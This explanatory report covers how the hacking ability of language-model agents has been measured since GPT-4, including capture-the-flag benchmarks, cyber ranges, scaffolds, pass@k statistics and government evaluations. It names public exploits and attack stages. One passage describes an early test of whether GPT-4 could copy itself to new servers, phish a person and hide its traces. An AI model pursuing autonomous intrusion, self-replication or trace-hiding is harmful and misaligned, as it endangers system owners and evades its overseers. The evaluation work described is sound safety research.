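# How fast language models have improved at hacking since GPT-4, and how to measure it

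## What an AI hacking agent is and how its skill is tested

A hacking agent is a language model set to attack a computer system over many steps. The model uses its knowledge to choose commands, and the software around it, known as the scaffold or tooling, runs them and returns the results. In mid-2023 an agent built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could break into a few of the easiest practice machines, but not reliably. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach "Critical" on its own scale of cybersecurity risk. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing each step.

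### How a model becomes an agent

A language model on its own reads text and produces text. It cannot open a file or connect to a server. The scaffold gives it those abilities, and testers call the model inside the underlying model. (Some sources say "base model", which is confusing, because developers also use that term for a model that has not yet had its final training.)

The simplest design is a loop. Chauvin (2024), in *End-to-end hacking with language models*, used it to connect GPT-4 to a terminal, the text window in which a user types commands, on a machine stocked with security tools. It works like this:

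1. The scaffold sends the model its task and the record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes down its thinking, then a command.
3. The scaffold picks the command out of the reply and runs it on the machine.
4. The scaffold adds the output to the record and sends everything back to the model.

The loop repeats until the model gives an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or text.

Suppose the task is to find a secret word in a folder. The model's first command lists the folder, which contains one file, note.txt. Its second command prints the file, which reads "WKH ZRUG LV ODQWHUQ". That looks like a simple cipher, so the third command runs a one-line program that moves every letter back three places. The output is "THE WORD IS LANTERN", and the model answers "lantern". If it had moved the letters four places, it would have seen nonsense and could have tried again, which a chatbot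 that answers once without running anything can't do.

Chauvin found step 3, running the commands, much harder to build than the steps around it. Some commands take too long, so the scaffold needs a time limit, but the task occasionally requires a long-running command. Others print more text than the model can take in. Still others wait for typed input, and a simple scaffold can't distinguish them from commands that have frozen. Chauvin kept a list of programs known to do this and had the scaffold periodically prompt another instance of GPT-4 to judge whether the current command was waiting for input.

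A failed attempt may therefore reflect a poorly designed scaffold rather than a lack of skill in the model. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, better tools, more attempts or a higher limit on how much text it can use.

That allowance is counted in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Two limits matter, and they are easy to confuse. The first is the context window, the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. OpenAI launched GPT-4 with a window of 8,192 tokens, or roughly a dozen pages, and offered a few customers a version with 32,768, or about 50 pages. An agent using the standard version has to fit the task, its earlier thinking, and every command with its output into those dozen pages. Chauvin's recorded demonstration, a short break-in on an easy machine, used 5,200 tokens.

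The token budget is the total number of tokens a model may read and write over a whole attempt. It can be far larger than the context window, because a scaffold can trim or summarise old material. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that has tested leading models since November 2023, allows 2.5 million tokens per task in its standard set-up for short tasks. It allows up to 100 million in its tests on simulated networks, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and still expects a bigger budget to improve the results.

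### Flaws, and how public they are

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a system's owner never meant to allow. An exploit is a program or input that takes advantage of it. For example, EternalBlue, the exploit GPT-4 used in Chauvin's demonstration, attacks a flaw in how older versions of Windows share files. It came from the US National Security Agency and leaked in 2017. The flaw is listed as CVE-2017-0144 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that identifies each flaw by a year and a serial number so that people know they are discussing the same one.

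The flaw was a zero-day while Microsoft did not know about it, meaning the maintainers had had zero days to fix it. Once Microsoft published a patch, it became a one-day, a publicly known flaw that remained open on every machine without the update. One-days are much easier to attack because a published description shows where to look, while an attacker has to discover a zero-day first.

People who test AI agents use "one-day" and "zero-day" in a slightly different sense. CVE-Bench, a public test built from known flaws in web applications, gives the agent a description of the vulnerability in its one-day configuration and only a general account of the task in its zero-day configuration. OpenAI used the zero-day version to test its model GPT-5.2. Both configurations use the same published flaws, so "zero-day" here means only that the agent is not given a description of the flaw. A model's training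 data could have included such a description, or even a finished exploit, a problem testers call contamination. A good score in a zero-day configuration therefore does not by itself prove that an agent can find flaws nobody has found before.

### Three kinds of test

Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which come from competitions for human hackers, are the oldest and most common test material. The organisers hide a secret string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program or website, and anyone who finds and exploits the weakness can read it. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) gathers 40 challenges from four competitions. In one, a website asks for a password and a one-time code. The player gets in by finding the login details in readable files and exploiting a programming error in how the site checks the one-time code. Other challenges involve breaking weak encryption or working out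 how a program works without its source code.

Marking is trivial because the string is either right or wrong. A challenge's difficulty can be measured by its first-solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took. In Cybench, this ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Cybench also splits each challenge into smaller questions, such as which file holds the login details or which file contains the error, so that an agent that gets only partway earns partial credit. UK AISI rates the difficulty of its own tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines an apprentice as someone with one to three years in the profession, a practitioner as someone with three to ten, and an expert as someone with at least ten.

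CTF challenges leave out most of what surrounds a single break-in. The designers lay out the route to the flag in advance, and the player knows that a route exists. OpenAI cautions that such tests cover isolated technical skills and do not measure whether a model can plan and run a realistic campaign against messy systems.

Tests on real software remove some of that artificiality, because nobody designed the flaws as puzzles. The tester installs a version of a real program with a known flaw in a sealed-off environment, and the agent tries to exploit it. CVE-Bench has 40 such challenges, drawn from software such as online shops, content-management systems and monitoring tools. OpenAI could run only 34 of them on its own infrastructure, and made the agent probe each application from outside, without its source code. The benchmark covers only web applications, and a flaw in one generally gives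 an attacker less than a flaw in an operating system does.

A cyber range is a whole simulated network. The agent might have to take over one machine, find login details there, use them to reach a second machine, and continue until it gets to some protected data. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete. If an agent had a 95% chance at each step and no second tries, it would finish about 19% of the time. Agents can usually retry, so their real odds are better, but the risk of failure still adds up over many steps, which helps explain how a model can be good at single challenges and still fail on a network. Testers can also count the steps an agent completes, which gives a finer score than pass or fail.

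Cyber ranges still differ from real networks. UK AISI describes its two ranges as small and undefended, and the agent starts with a foothold inside. OpenAI's ranges also had no defenders, and they lacked the clutter that builds up on machines people use, which makes the right path easier to see. For these reasons, OpenAI treats excellent results on CTF challenges, CVE-Bench and its ranges together as necessary but not sufficient for its "High" cyber rating, the level below Critical.

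### One attempt or many

Language models do not give the same answer every time, so an agent may fail a challenge on Monday and solve it on Tuesday with nothing changed. Testers therefore need to specify how many tries count. Pass@1 is the chance of solving a task in a single attempt. Pass@k is the chance of solving it at least once in k attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

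pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 10% chance per attempt, twelve attempts give a pass@12 of about 72%.

That conversion works for a single task but not for an average over a whole test. Suppose two agents both have a pass@1 of 10% on a hundred challenges. One has a 10% chance of solving each challenge, so its pass@12 is 72%. The other always solves the same ten and never the rest, so its pass@12 is still 10%. A reader therefore cannot work out pass@12 from an average pass@1 alone, and the two kinds of score should not go on the same graph.

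Whether pass@1 or pass@k is the better measure depends on the attacker. Pass@k suits someone attacking a copy of a program on their own computer, who can try as many times as their resources allow. Against a live system, repeated failures may set off an alarm, which OpenAI gives as one reason for using pass@1 on CVE-Bench. For the same model, OpenAI reported pass@12 on CTF challenges and counted a range scenario as passed if the agent succeeded at least once in 16 trials. UK AISI usually runs every task ten times and averages the success rates, which gives an estimate of pass@1.

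### The models of 2023 and 2024

Seven releases account for most of the results from these two years.

- GPT-4, 14 March 2023. Willison (2023) quoted OpenAI's announcement on the day. The early agent experiments ran on this model, mostly with the small window described above.
- GPT-4 Turbo, 6 November 2023. OpenAI presented it at its first developer conference, as Crouse (2023), in *OpenAI DevDay*, reported. The window grew to 128,000 tokens, more than 300 pages, and OpenAI cut the price of text going into the model to a third. Agents benefit from that more than most uses, since a simple loop sends the record back to the model at every step.
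- GPT-4o, 13 May 2024. It accepts sound, images and video as well as text. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) put it level with GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, so there was no obvious reason to expect a jump in hacking.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June 2024, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Goldman (2024), in *Anthropic's rivalry with OpenAI heats up*, noted that it came only a month after GPT-4o. It had a window of 200,000 tokens. In an internal test of fixing and extending existing software, Anthropic found that it solved 64% of the problems, against 38% for Claude 3 Opus, the company's previous best.
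- o1-preview, 12 September 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI (2024) initially offered it to developers without function calling, a built-in way for a model to request the use of a tool, which made it an awkward basis for an agent.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet again, 22 October 2024. Anthropic upgraded the model and kept the name. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real open-source software, the score rose from 33.4% to 49.0%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). The new version could also operate a computer through its screen, moving the cursor and clicking, though often clumsily.
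- o1, 5 December 2024, the full version. OpenAI (2024) attributed its abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, here applied to its chain of thought. British and American government institutes tested it before release, as NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records.

Two models with quite different coding ability share the name "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", so a score under that name from the second half of 2024 could belong to either. Only the date or the exact version number identifies which model was tested.

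o1 came out just under 21 months after GPT-4. How fast did hacking ability grow over that time, and has the pace held since? Test scores give part of the answer, and so does the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete with a given reliability. How much of the growth came from better models, and how much from better scaffolds, more attempts and larger budgets? And what date did the trend imply for the first agent able to carry out an attack reliably from start to finish without human help?

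## Setting the baseline with GPT-4 in 2023

GPT-4 in mid-2023 is the natural starting point for measuring how fast hacking agents have improved. Several researchers tested it on practice machines that year. Its success rate ranged from 23% to 86%, largely because they gave it different tasks and different amounts of help.

### Two machines out of seven

In the summer of 2023, at a training programme for AI safety researchers, Timothée Chauvin ran the experiment behind the loop described above, and he wrote it up informally the following April. He used gpt-4-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, with the small context window of about 8,000 tokens. The model worked through a terminal on a virtual machine running Kali Linux, which comes with hacking tools installed. The scaffold ran outside that machine, so the agent could not read its own code. GPT-4 chose the commands, and Chauvin approved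 each one before it ran in case it was dangerous, though none turned out to be.

The targets came from Hack The Box, a training website that hosts deliberately vulnerable machines. Chauvin picked seven machines rated easy out of about 300 on the site. GPT-4 broke into two of them, Blue and Legacy, at least once each. It seemed close to solving a third, Jerry, when Chauvin stopped the run by mistake. It solved none reliably. Because Chauvin kept improving the scaffold, he never measured success rates and could give only a rough figure of one success in "a low 1-digit number of tries".

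The recorded break-in, on Blue, cost $2.40. At the time, GPT-4 cost $30 per million tokens read and $60 per million written, so $2.40 bought at most 80,000 tokens. That is about 15 times the 5,200 tokens the session filled in the context window, because a simple loop resends the earlier text at every step and the user is charged for it each time.

The fastest human on Hack The Box solved Blue in two minutes, which Chauvin priced at about $8, assuming $250 an hour. GPT-4 was cheaper on this machine, provided it succeeded. Chauvin guessed that a much more elaborate scaffold, in which many copies of the model work on separate subtasks, could multiply the cost by 100 before more spending stopped being worthwhile. Harder machines could multiply it by another 100. He warned that either guess could be off by a factor of ten.

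### Why the agent failed

Some failures were GPT-4's own mistakes. It would find the right vulnerability, try to exploit it the wrong way, conclude that the vulnerability was not exploitable, and move on. It also had trouble with unfamiliar tools. Chauvin built a text-based web browser for it, and GPT-4 routinely made up commands even though its instructions listed the real ones.

More often, the scaffold was at fault. The context window filled up, or a web page contained a button or form that the browsing tool did not support. The terminal also caused problems besides the slow and silent commands already described. An attacker often needs several terminals at once, for example to keep a server running in one while testing it from another. The agent also needs a way to interrupt a program, and the usual key combination does not always work.

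Nested programs were even harder to handle. A command can start Python, which can start a shell (a program that accepts typed commands), which can start another shell. To judge whether the terminal is waiting for input, the scaffold has to identify which of these programs is in control. Chauvin could have given the whole history to the second copy of GPT-4 that made this judgement, but that cost too much in 2023, so the scaffold relied on a best guess.

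In other cases the two kinds of error compounded each other. In one, GPT-4 had broken into a machine and was looking for the flag. It tried to move to a folder and list its contents in a single command, which caused a partial error in the scaffold. Listing the folder directly would have worked, but GPT-4 tried variations on the failed command until it ran out of tokens.

Scaffold errors were the most common, so the result of two out of seven reflects a few weeks of programming more than the limits of GPT-4. The model already had knowledge of many vulnerabilities, techniques and tools, and Chauvin thought most hacking depends more on such knowledge and on patient exploration than on complex reasoning. He expected effective, reliable agents by about 2026, mainly because the underlying models would improve.

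### How little two out of seven pins down

Suppose the seven machines were a random sample of easy ones, and GPT-4 had some true rate p of solving such a machine. A 95% confidence interval gives the values of p that fit the result reasonably well. The standard exact method finds the low rate at which two or more successes would be a 2.5% fluke, and the high rate at which two or fewer would be:

1 − (1 − p)^7 − 7p(1 − p)^6 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 4%

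(1 − p)^7 + 7p(1 − p)^6 + 21p²(1 − p)^5 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 71%

So the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 71%. If Chauvin had not stopped the run on Jerry, and GPT-4 had solved it, the interval would be 10% to 82%. A later agent that solves half of all easy machines could have more than ten times GPT-4's success rate, or a lower one. If GPT-4 had been tested on 100 machines with the same success rate, the interval would shrink to about 20% to 39%.

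Even that calculation is generous, because it accounts only for chance. Chauvin chose easy machines rather than a random sample, which raises the score relative to Hack The Box as a whole. But he did not always check that an agent with only a terminal could solve them, which may lower it. Most machines on the site involve a vulnerable website, and he ran out of time before the browsing tool produced any successes. The number of attempts varied and the scaffold changed between them, so the result is not a pass@k for any k.

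### Experts at the keyboard

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) got higher scores from GPT-4 in *PentestGPT*, with a person in place of the scaffold. They studied penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. They used 13 practice machines from Hack The Box and a similar site, VulnHub, and divided the work into 182 subtasks, such as scanning a machine for open services or cracking a password.

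GPT-4 proposed each step in a chat window, and a certified penetration tester carried it out and typed back the result. The tester was told not to add advice or correct even obvious mistakes. GPT-4 solved four of the seven easy machines, one of the four medium ones and neither of the two hard ones. It completed 95 subtasks, or 52% of the total. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, solved one easy machine, and Google's Bard solved two easy ones.

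The testers still helped more than those instructions suggest. They operated graphical programs using their own expertise, described images in words, and repaired commands written for an older version of a tool. A person also knows when a terminal is waiting for input. Chauvin's scaffold failed in these same places. That could explain much of the gap between four out of seven and two out of seven, if the gap is more than luck.

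The models failed most often because they lost track of what they had already found. On one machine, the plain model found that it could upload files but did not connect this with a website on the same machine that displayed them. PentestGPT, the tool the paper is named after, is meant to fix this by splitting the work among three separate conversations with the model. One keeps a tree of tasks, marked as done, failed or still to do, and picks the next task. Another turns that task into commands, and the third condenses the output. With the tool, GPT-4 solved six of the seven easy machines and two of the four medium ones. A person still carried out the commands and could correct the tree.

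Deng and colleagues then tried the tool on ten machines in current use on Hack The Box, five easy and five medium, with five attempts at each. This is the best evidence from 2023 on reliability:

- It succeeded in 17 of the 50 attempts, or 34%. The split was 15 of 25 on easy machines and 2 of 25 on medium ones.
- It solved five of the ten machines at least once. (Elsewhere the paper gives totals of four and six, but the results for individual machines add up to five.)
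- It solved only one machine, Sau, on all five attempts.

The same runs would let an advertiser truthfully report 50% and a sceptic 10%. The model fees came to $131.50, or about $7.70 per successful attempt, excluding the experts' time.

### Starting from inside

Andreas Happe and colleagues at TU Wien had the model work without a person's help, but on a narrower task, privilege escalation. In this kind of attack, someone who already has an ordinary account on a machine tries to gain the powers of its administrator, called root on Linux.

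In *Getting pwn'd by AI*, Happe and Cito (2023) let GPT-3.5 run commands on one deliberately vulnerable Linux machine and reported that it "routinely" became root. They repeated the run tens of times, with varying results, but gave no success rate. GPT-3.5 did well here, even though the stronger GPT-4 was unreliable on Hack The Box, because this machine had several weaknesses, any one of which was enough to become root, and the usual route took only a couple of steps. When GPT-3.5 found programs that needed a further step to exploit, it did not follow them up.

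The second study, *Evaluating LLMs for Privilege-Escalation Scenarios* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2023), introduced a fixed set of 13 test cases, each a fresh virtual machine with a single planted weakness. With a limit of 20 commands and a 4,096-token context window, GPT-4 solved between three and five of them, depending on how the scaffold stored its earlier work. Doubling both limits raised the best result to seven out of 13, or 54%. The extra commands probably mattered more than the bigger window, which GPT-4 hardly used. Three of the seven successes came after the thirtieth command, so the same run would have solved four under the old limit.

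A one-sentence hint for each case had a similar effect. With hints and some memory of its earlier work, GPT-4 solved eight of the 13 cases under the smaller limits. Some hints gave away a lot. One named the exact script that the machine regularly ran as root. A test can therefore run without human intervention and still include human help, written into the prompt beforehand.

GPT-4 had the most difficulty with weaknesses that an attacker exploits by changing a scheduled job and coming back after it has run. It rarely solved these, and only with hints. All the models tested repeated nearly identical commands. Several times, GPT-3.5 printed a file containing the root password, picked out the password and searched for it in the same file, but never tried to log in with it. GPT-4 once downloaded a useful script but failed to run it because the machine's Python program had a slightly different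 name. It then moved on to something else, whereas Chauvin's agent had got stuck repeating itself.

In a later version of the study, with 12 cases, one professional penetration tester solved nine without hints. GPT-4 Turbo, given 60 commands per case and no hints, solved between four and eight. Since even a professional did not solve every case without hints, GPT-4 should not be judged against a score of 100%. But Happe and colleagues recorded only one run for each case and set-up, so it is impossible to tell a reliable success from a lucky one.

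| Test of GPT-4 | What a person did | Solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauvin, easy machines | Approved each command | 2 of 7 | 4–71% |
| Deng and colleagues, easy machines, plain model | Carried out each command | 4 of 7 | 18–90% |
| Deng and colleagues, easy machines, with PentestGPT | Carried out each command | 6 of 7 | 42–99.6% |
| Deng and colleagues, live machines, at least once in five tries | Carried out each command | 5 of 10 | 19–81% |
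| Happe and colleagues, best run without hints | Nothing during the run | 7 of 13 | 25–81% |

Any rate between 42% and 71% falls inside all five intervals, so chance alone could account for most of the spread, even before allowing for differences between the tests. None of these results alone can support a precise growth rate. UK AISI's tests provide a slightly later starting point and use more consistent methods.

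### Old machines and published answers

Players who solve a practice machine often publish a walkthrough, which a model may have read in training. Walkthroughs existed for Chauvin's machines, and he thought GPT-4 had probably seen some of them several times. He did not get to try machines released after its training data ended. He also pointed out that contamination is a matter of degree. A model may have read a walkthrough of the exact machine, or only about its type of flaw, or only about how computers work in general. Human hackers read about types of flaw too, so the test is unfair only if the model has read the walkthrough.

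Deng and colleagues tried to rule out that the models had seen solutions in training. They asked the models whether they knew the machines, and stated that all their test machines dated from after 2021. The models' answers are weak evidence, since a model may fail to recognise a machine by name and still reproduce parts of its solution. The dates are doubtful too, because the paper illustrates PentestGPT with a machine called Carrier and cites a forum thread from September 2018 for it. They also entered PentestGPT in a capture-the-flag contest from 2021, where it solved nine of 21 challenges and would have placed 24th among 248 teams. But solutions had had time to circulate, and the tool got five tries at each challenge. The live machines are better evidence because they were recent.

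Purpose-built machines avoid the problem of published walkthroughs, but Happe and colleagues took the types of weakness in theirs from popular online courses. Their test is a fair check of whether a model can apply textbook techniques, though it reveals little about how the model would perform on anything new.

Scores can depend more on the choice of tasks than on the choice of model. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of published flaws. *AutoPentest* (Henke, 2025) tested an agent built on the newer GPT-4o on three Hack The Box machines, and the agent completed 15–25% of the subtasks. GPT-4 had completed 52% of a different set in 2023, with an expert running the commands. GPT-4o's lower score doesn't show that models got worse at hacking between 2023 and 2025, because the tasks were different.

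### What assessors said about autonomy

OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 before its release. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code fitted in its context window, but it was poor at building exploits for them. OpenAI concluded that it was no improvement on existing tools for scouting a target, exploiting flaws or moving through a network. The report gives no scores, so it can't serve as a numerical baseline. Its findings are consistent with what Chauvin saw, though, because GPT-4 broke into Blue with the leaked EternalBlue exploit, which is much easier than writing one.

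The same report describes an early test of autonomy by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Its researchers put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. They tested whether it could acquire resources and copy itself to new servers. Component tasks included phishing a particular person and hiding its traces. GPT-4 was ineffective at these tasks, but the researchers had only early versions, which lacked the released model's longer context window and better problem-solving, and they could not train the model further for the task.

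As of February 2024, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) still saw no evidence that language models could complete several phases of an attack without human intervention. Its report *Hacking with AI* cited a general test of agents in which GPT-4, the strongest of 27 models, completed 42% of command-line tasks and 29% of web-browsing tasks. DFRLab judged that such rates might be good enough for scouting targets, where a failure has minor consequences, but not for a whole attack.

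Adding a human did not always solve the problem either. In June 2023, DFRLab had four people, three of whom had never written code, play hacking games for a week with help from either GPT-3.5 or Google Search. GPT-3.5 quickly supplied simple commands, but it also gave wrong answers confidently, and one of them misled a player for more than an hour. The penetration testers who worked with GPT-4 in the PentestGPT study, by contrast, were experts. Human involvement can raise a score or waste time, so a baseline has to specify who the person was as well as what they did.

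DFRLab's conclusion about autonomy was reasonable given the public evidence, but published results lagged behind the experiments. In July 2023, Chauvin's agent had already scanned a machine, broken into it and searched it for the flag. A human approved the commands but chose none of them. Chauvin published the result nine months later.

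## Comparing models on capture-the-flag challenges

Starting in 2024, several groups tested successive models on the same capture-the-flag challenges, which makes a trend easier to see than in the scattered studies of 2023. Their results suggest that models improved little before the spring of 2024 and clearly improved in the second half of the year. Most of the challenge sets are too small to measure that improvement precisely, and the easier sets soon became too easy for the agents.

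### University challenges

The largest public set of challenges comes from CSAW, an annual contest that students at New York University organise. In *NYU CTF Bench*, Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) collected 200 challenges from the 2017 to 2023 contests and checked by hand that each still worked. Just over half involve cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

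The agent could run commands, create files, translate a compiled program back into something like source code, check a flag, or give up. Each model had five attempts at each challenge, and one success was enough. The paper gives scores as percentages for each category, which convert into whole challenges:

- GPT-4 solved 10 of the 200, or 5%. (The scaffold connected to two versions of GPT-4 Turbo, not to the original model.)
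- GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3 solved eight each, or 4%.
- Mixtral and LLaMA 3, two models that anyone can download, solved none.

GPT-4 was a generation ahead of GPT-3.5, but their results differed by only two challenges out of 200. Either the extra ability made little difference to hacking, or the challenges were too hard for it to show. GPT-4 did run out of context less often, in 5% of its failures compared with 25% for GPT-3.5, which had a smaller context window. Running out of context had also been a frequent problem for Chauvin's agent in 2023. Most of GPT-4's failures came from giving up (38%), reaching the limit on rounds (25%) or submitting a wrong answer (25%).

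Shao and colleagues also compared the models with human teams. GPT-4 earned 300 points in the 2023 qualifying round, where the median of 1,176 teams was 225. Claude 3 earned 1,500 in the 2022 final, above the median of 1,321, but no points in either 2023 round. As Zhang and colleagues pointed out, the 2023 contest took place after Claude's training data ended, so it may have reproduced 2022 solutions from its training data. Points are also a coarse measure, because a single challenge can be worth 500 and Claude's whole score could have come from three challenges.

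### Cybench and the 11-minute limit

Zhang and colleagues wanted harder and more recent challenges for Cybench. They chose professional-level contests held between 2022 and 2024, and took 17 of the 40 challenges from a Hack The Box contest that drew 4,493 teams. (InterCode-CTF, an earlier set for high-school students, had taken its makers an average of 3.5 minutes per challenge.)

Cybench tested eight models with the same scaffold. Each model had one attempt per challenge, with at most 15 steps, and could see only its instructions and its last three steps. In a second run, each model worked through a challenge's subtasks in order, with up to five steps per subtask.

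| Model | Challenges solved without subtasks | Score | Average share of subtasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 7 | 17.5% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 12.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 10.0% | 36.8% |
| o1-preview | 4 | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 7.5% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 3 | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 7.5% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 5.0% | 8.2% |

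The results differed sharply by first-solve time. Between them, the models solved eight of the 11 challenges that the fastest human team had solved within 11 minutes. Without the subtasks, no model solved any of the other 29. With them, GPT-4o solved one that had taken humans 52 minutes. The hardest challenge, a cryptography puzzle that took humans almost 25 hours, requires several separate insights. No model solved it, even when the subtasks pointed to the right technique.

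The 11-minute limit is approximate. Cybench has no challenge with a first-solve time between 11 and 20 minutes, so the true limit could lie anywhere in that gap. First-solve times are also rough, because they include all the contest time before anyone solved a challenge, whether or not the team that solved it was working on it throughout. Teams also differ in size, and for one of the four contests the figures cover only the top eight teams.

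### Why 7 out of 40 is no better than 5

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven challenges and GPT-4o solved five. To see how much that means, treat the 40 challenges as a random sample of all the similar ones that Zhang and colleagues could have chosen. The standard error is the typical distance between the score on such a sample and the score on the whole population. For a proportion p measured on n challenges, it is

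√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.175 × 0.825/40) ≈ 0.060

Claude's score is 17.5%, with a standard error of about 6 points, and GPT-4o's is 12.5%, with a standard error of about 5 points. If each model had faced its own random sample of challenges, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.060² + 0.052²), or about 8 points, which is larger than the observed difference of 5 points. Each model would need to attempt about 400 challenges for a 5-point difference to reach two standard errors.

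Both models attempted the same 40 challenges, so a better comparison is to count only those that one model solved and the other failed, since the rest don't help show which is stronger. In the case most favorable to Claude, it solved the same five challenges as GPT-4o and two more. If the models were equally good, each of those two challenges would be as likely to have been solved by one model as by the other, and the same model would have solved both half the time. That is too little evidence to rank the two models, let alone calculate a rate of progress.

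More attempts at each challenge reduce the effect of luck on the results, but the set still contains only 40 challenges, and a different 40 might have favored another model.

### The same challenges with more room

In late 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and its British counterpart (UK AISI) tested two models before their release: the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, a month later, o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They also reran the earlier models when they tested o1. US AISI used Cybench with a simple scaffold, allowing ten attempts at each challenge and up to 100 steps per attempt. The table shows the December results alongside Zhang and colleagues' original scores.

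| Model | One attempt, 15 steps | Average of ten attempts, 100 steps | Solved at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 21.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 17.5% | 26.2% | 32.5% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 25.8% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | not tested | 29.8% | 35.0% |
| o1 | not tested | 34.5% | 45.0% |

Every model that took both tests did much better in the second, and o1-preview's score more than doubled. All four models in the November test, including GPT-4o, passed the earlier 11-minute limit by solving a challenge with a first-solve time of 75 minutes at least once in ten attempts. The original set-up was partly responsible for that limit. US AISI found that a cap of 15 steps would have cut every model's score significantly, whereas raising the cap from 50 steps to 100 added less than one point to the October Claude's score.

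These figures give the best Cybench estimate of progress during 2024. GPT-4o solved 11 challenges at least once, and o1 solved 18. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that o1 solved every challenge that any of the other models did, so its results differed from GPT-4o's on seven challenges, all of which o1 solved. If the two models were equally good, the chance of the same model solving all seven would be 2 × (1/2)^7, or about 1.6%. That is decent evidence of a real gain in the seven months between the two launches. o1 also solved four challenges that the October Claude did not, but a result that one-sided would happen by chance one time in eight.

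The gain was also narrow. The three challenges that only o1 solved were all in cryptography, where o1's training in step-by-step reasoning may have helped most. Their first-solve times were 36, 42 and 65 minutes, and o1 solved the 42-minute one in all ten attempts.

Scores also changed when the same model was tested again. The October Claude averaged 26.5% in November and 29.8% in December, and GPT-4o went from 19.0% to 21.0%. Between the two rounds, the testers adjusted their agents because o1 had trouble calling tools, which may explain the change. A three-point improvement from one model to the next could easily come from the same kind of variation.

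Neither test includes the original GPT-4. GPT-4o is a reasonable substitute for GPT-4 Turbo, since OpenAI reported that the two perform about equally well on English text and code, but Cybench doesn't measure how much models improved between March 2023 and the spring of 2024.

### OpenAI's three levels

OpenAI sorted its own challenges by whether they required high-school, college or professional skills. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a set of 172. GPT-4o had ten attempts at each, with up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. It solved 19% of the high-school challenges, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones (probably a single challenge). It often started with a sensible approach and corrected mistakes in its own code, but it rarely switched approaches when the first one failed. It also sometimes printed files so large that they filled its context window.

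On Cybench, which also calls its challenges professional, GPT-4o solved 27.5% in ten attempts. The extra steps that US AISI allowed cannot explain such a gap, because GPT-4o had solved 12.5% in a single attempt of 15 steps, so the difference must lie mainly in the challenges. Cybench includes several that the first human team solved within minutes. By 2025, at least, OpenAI required every college and professional challenge to involve two or more linked steps of exploitation, and excluded any that a player could solve by copying a textbook example. Labels such as "professional" therefore don't indicate the same difficulty in different sets.

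In August 2025, 15 months after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI stopped reporting results on the high-school challenges because they had become too easy to provide a useful signal about risk, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The card also covers a version of the larger model that OpenAI trained for hacking. That training included the college challenges, so OpenAI left this version's college score off the chart. Few testers can rule out contamination so easily, because they rarely know what a model was trained on.

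### The UK institute's difficulty levels

Of the series described here, UK AISI's has tested models by difficulty level the longest. Its four levels, from lowest to highest, are technical non-expert (someone like a software engineer who knows little about security), apprentice, practitioner and expert. Reviewers rate each task separately for skills such as finding flaws, exploiting them and working with networks, so a task can be at apprentice level for one skill and non-expert level for another.

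In the joint tests, the institute used 47 tasks, 15 from CSAW and 32 written privately. The November results, with ten attempts at each task, were:

| Level | Tasks | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 29 | 52% | 82% | 90% |
| Apprentice | 14 | 0% | 29% | 36% |

The gap between GPT-4o and either Claude model is much larger here than on Cybench. On the non-expert tasks, GPT-4o and the October Claude are 38 points apart, which is more than three standard errors. Some of that gap may come from the scaffold, which the testers had tuned mainly for the two Claude models. The difference between the two Claudes is small enough to be chance. At apprentice level, they scored 36% and 29%, a difference of one task (five against four).

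UK AISI also tested how much help the October Claude would have needed on tasks it had failed. On one, Claude sometimes suggested the right flaw but could not exploit it, even after a tester supplied the strategy and the outline of a program. On another, it found every device on a small network and made a correct plan, but failed to carry it out. On a third, a practitioner-to-expert task, it reliably found two of three flaws but made no progress on the cryptographic one, with or without hints. In these cases at least, Claude's weakness was turning an idea into a working attack.

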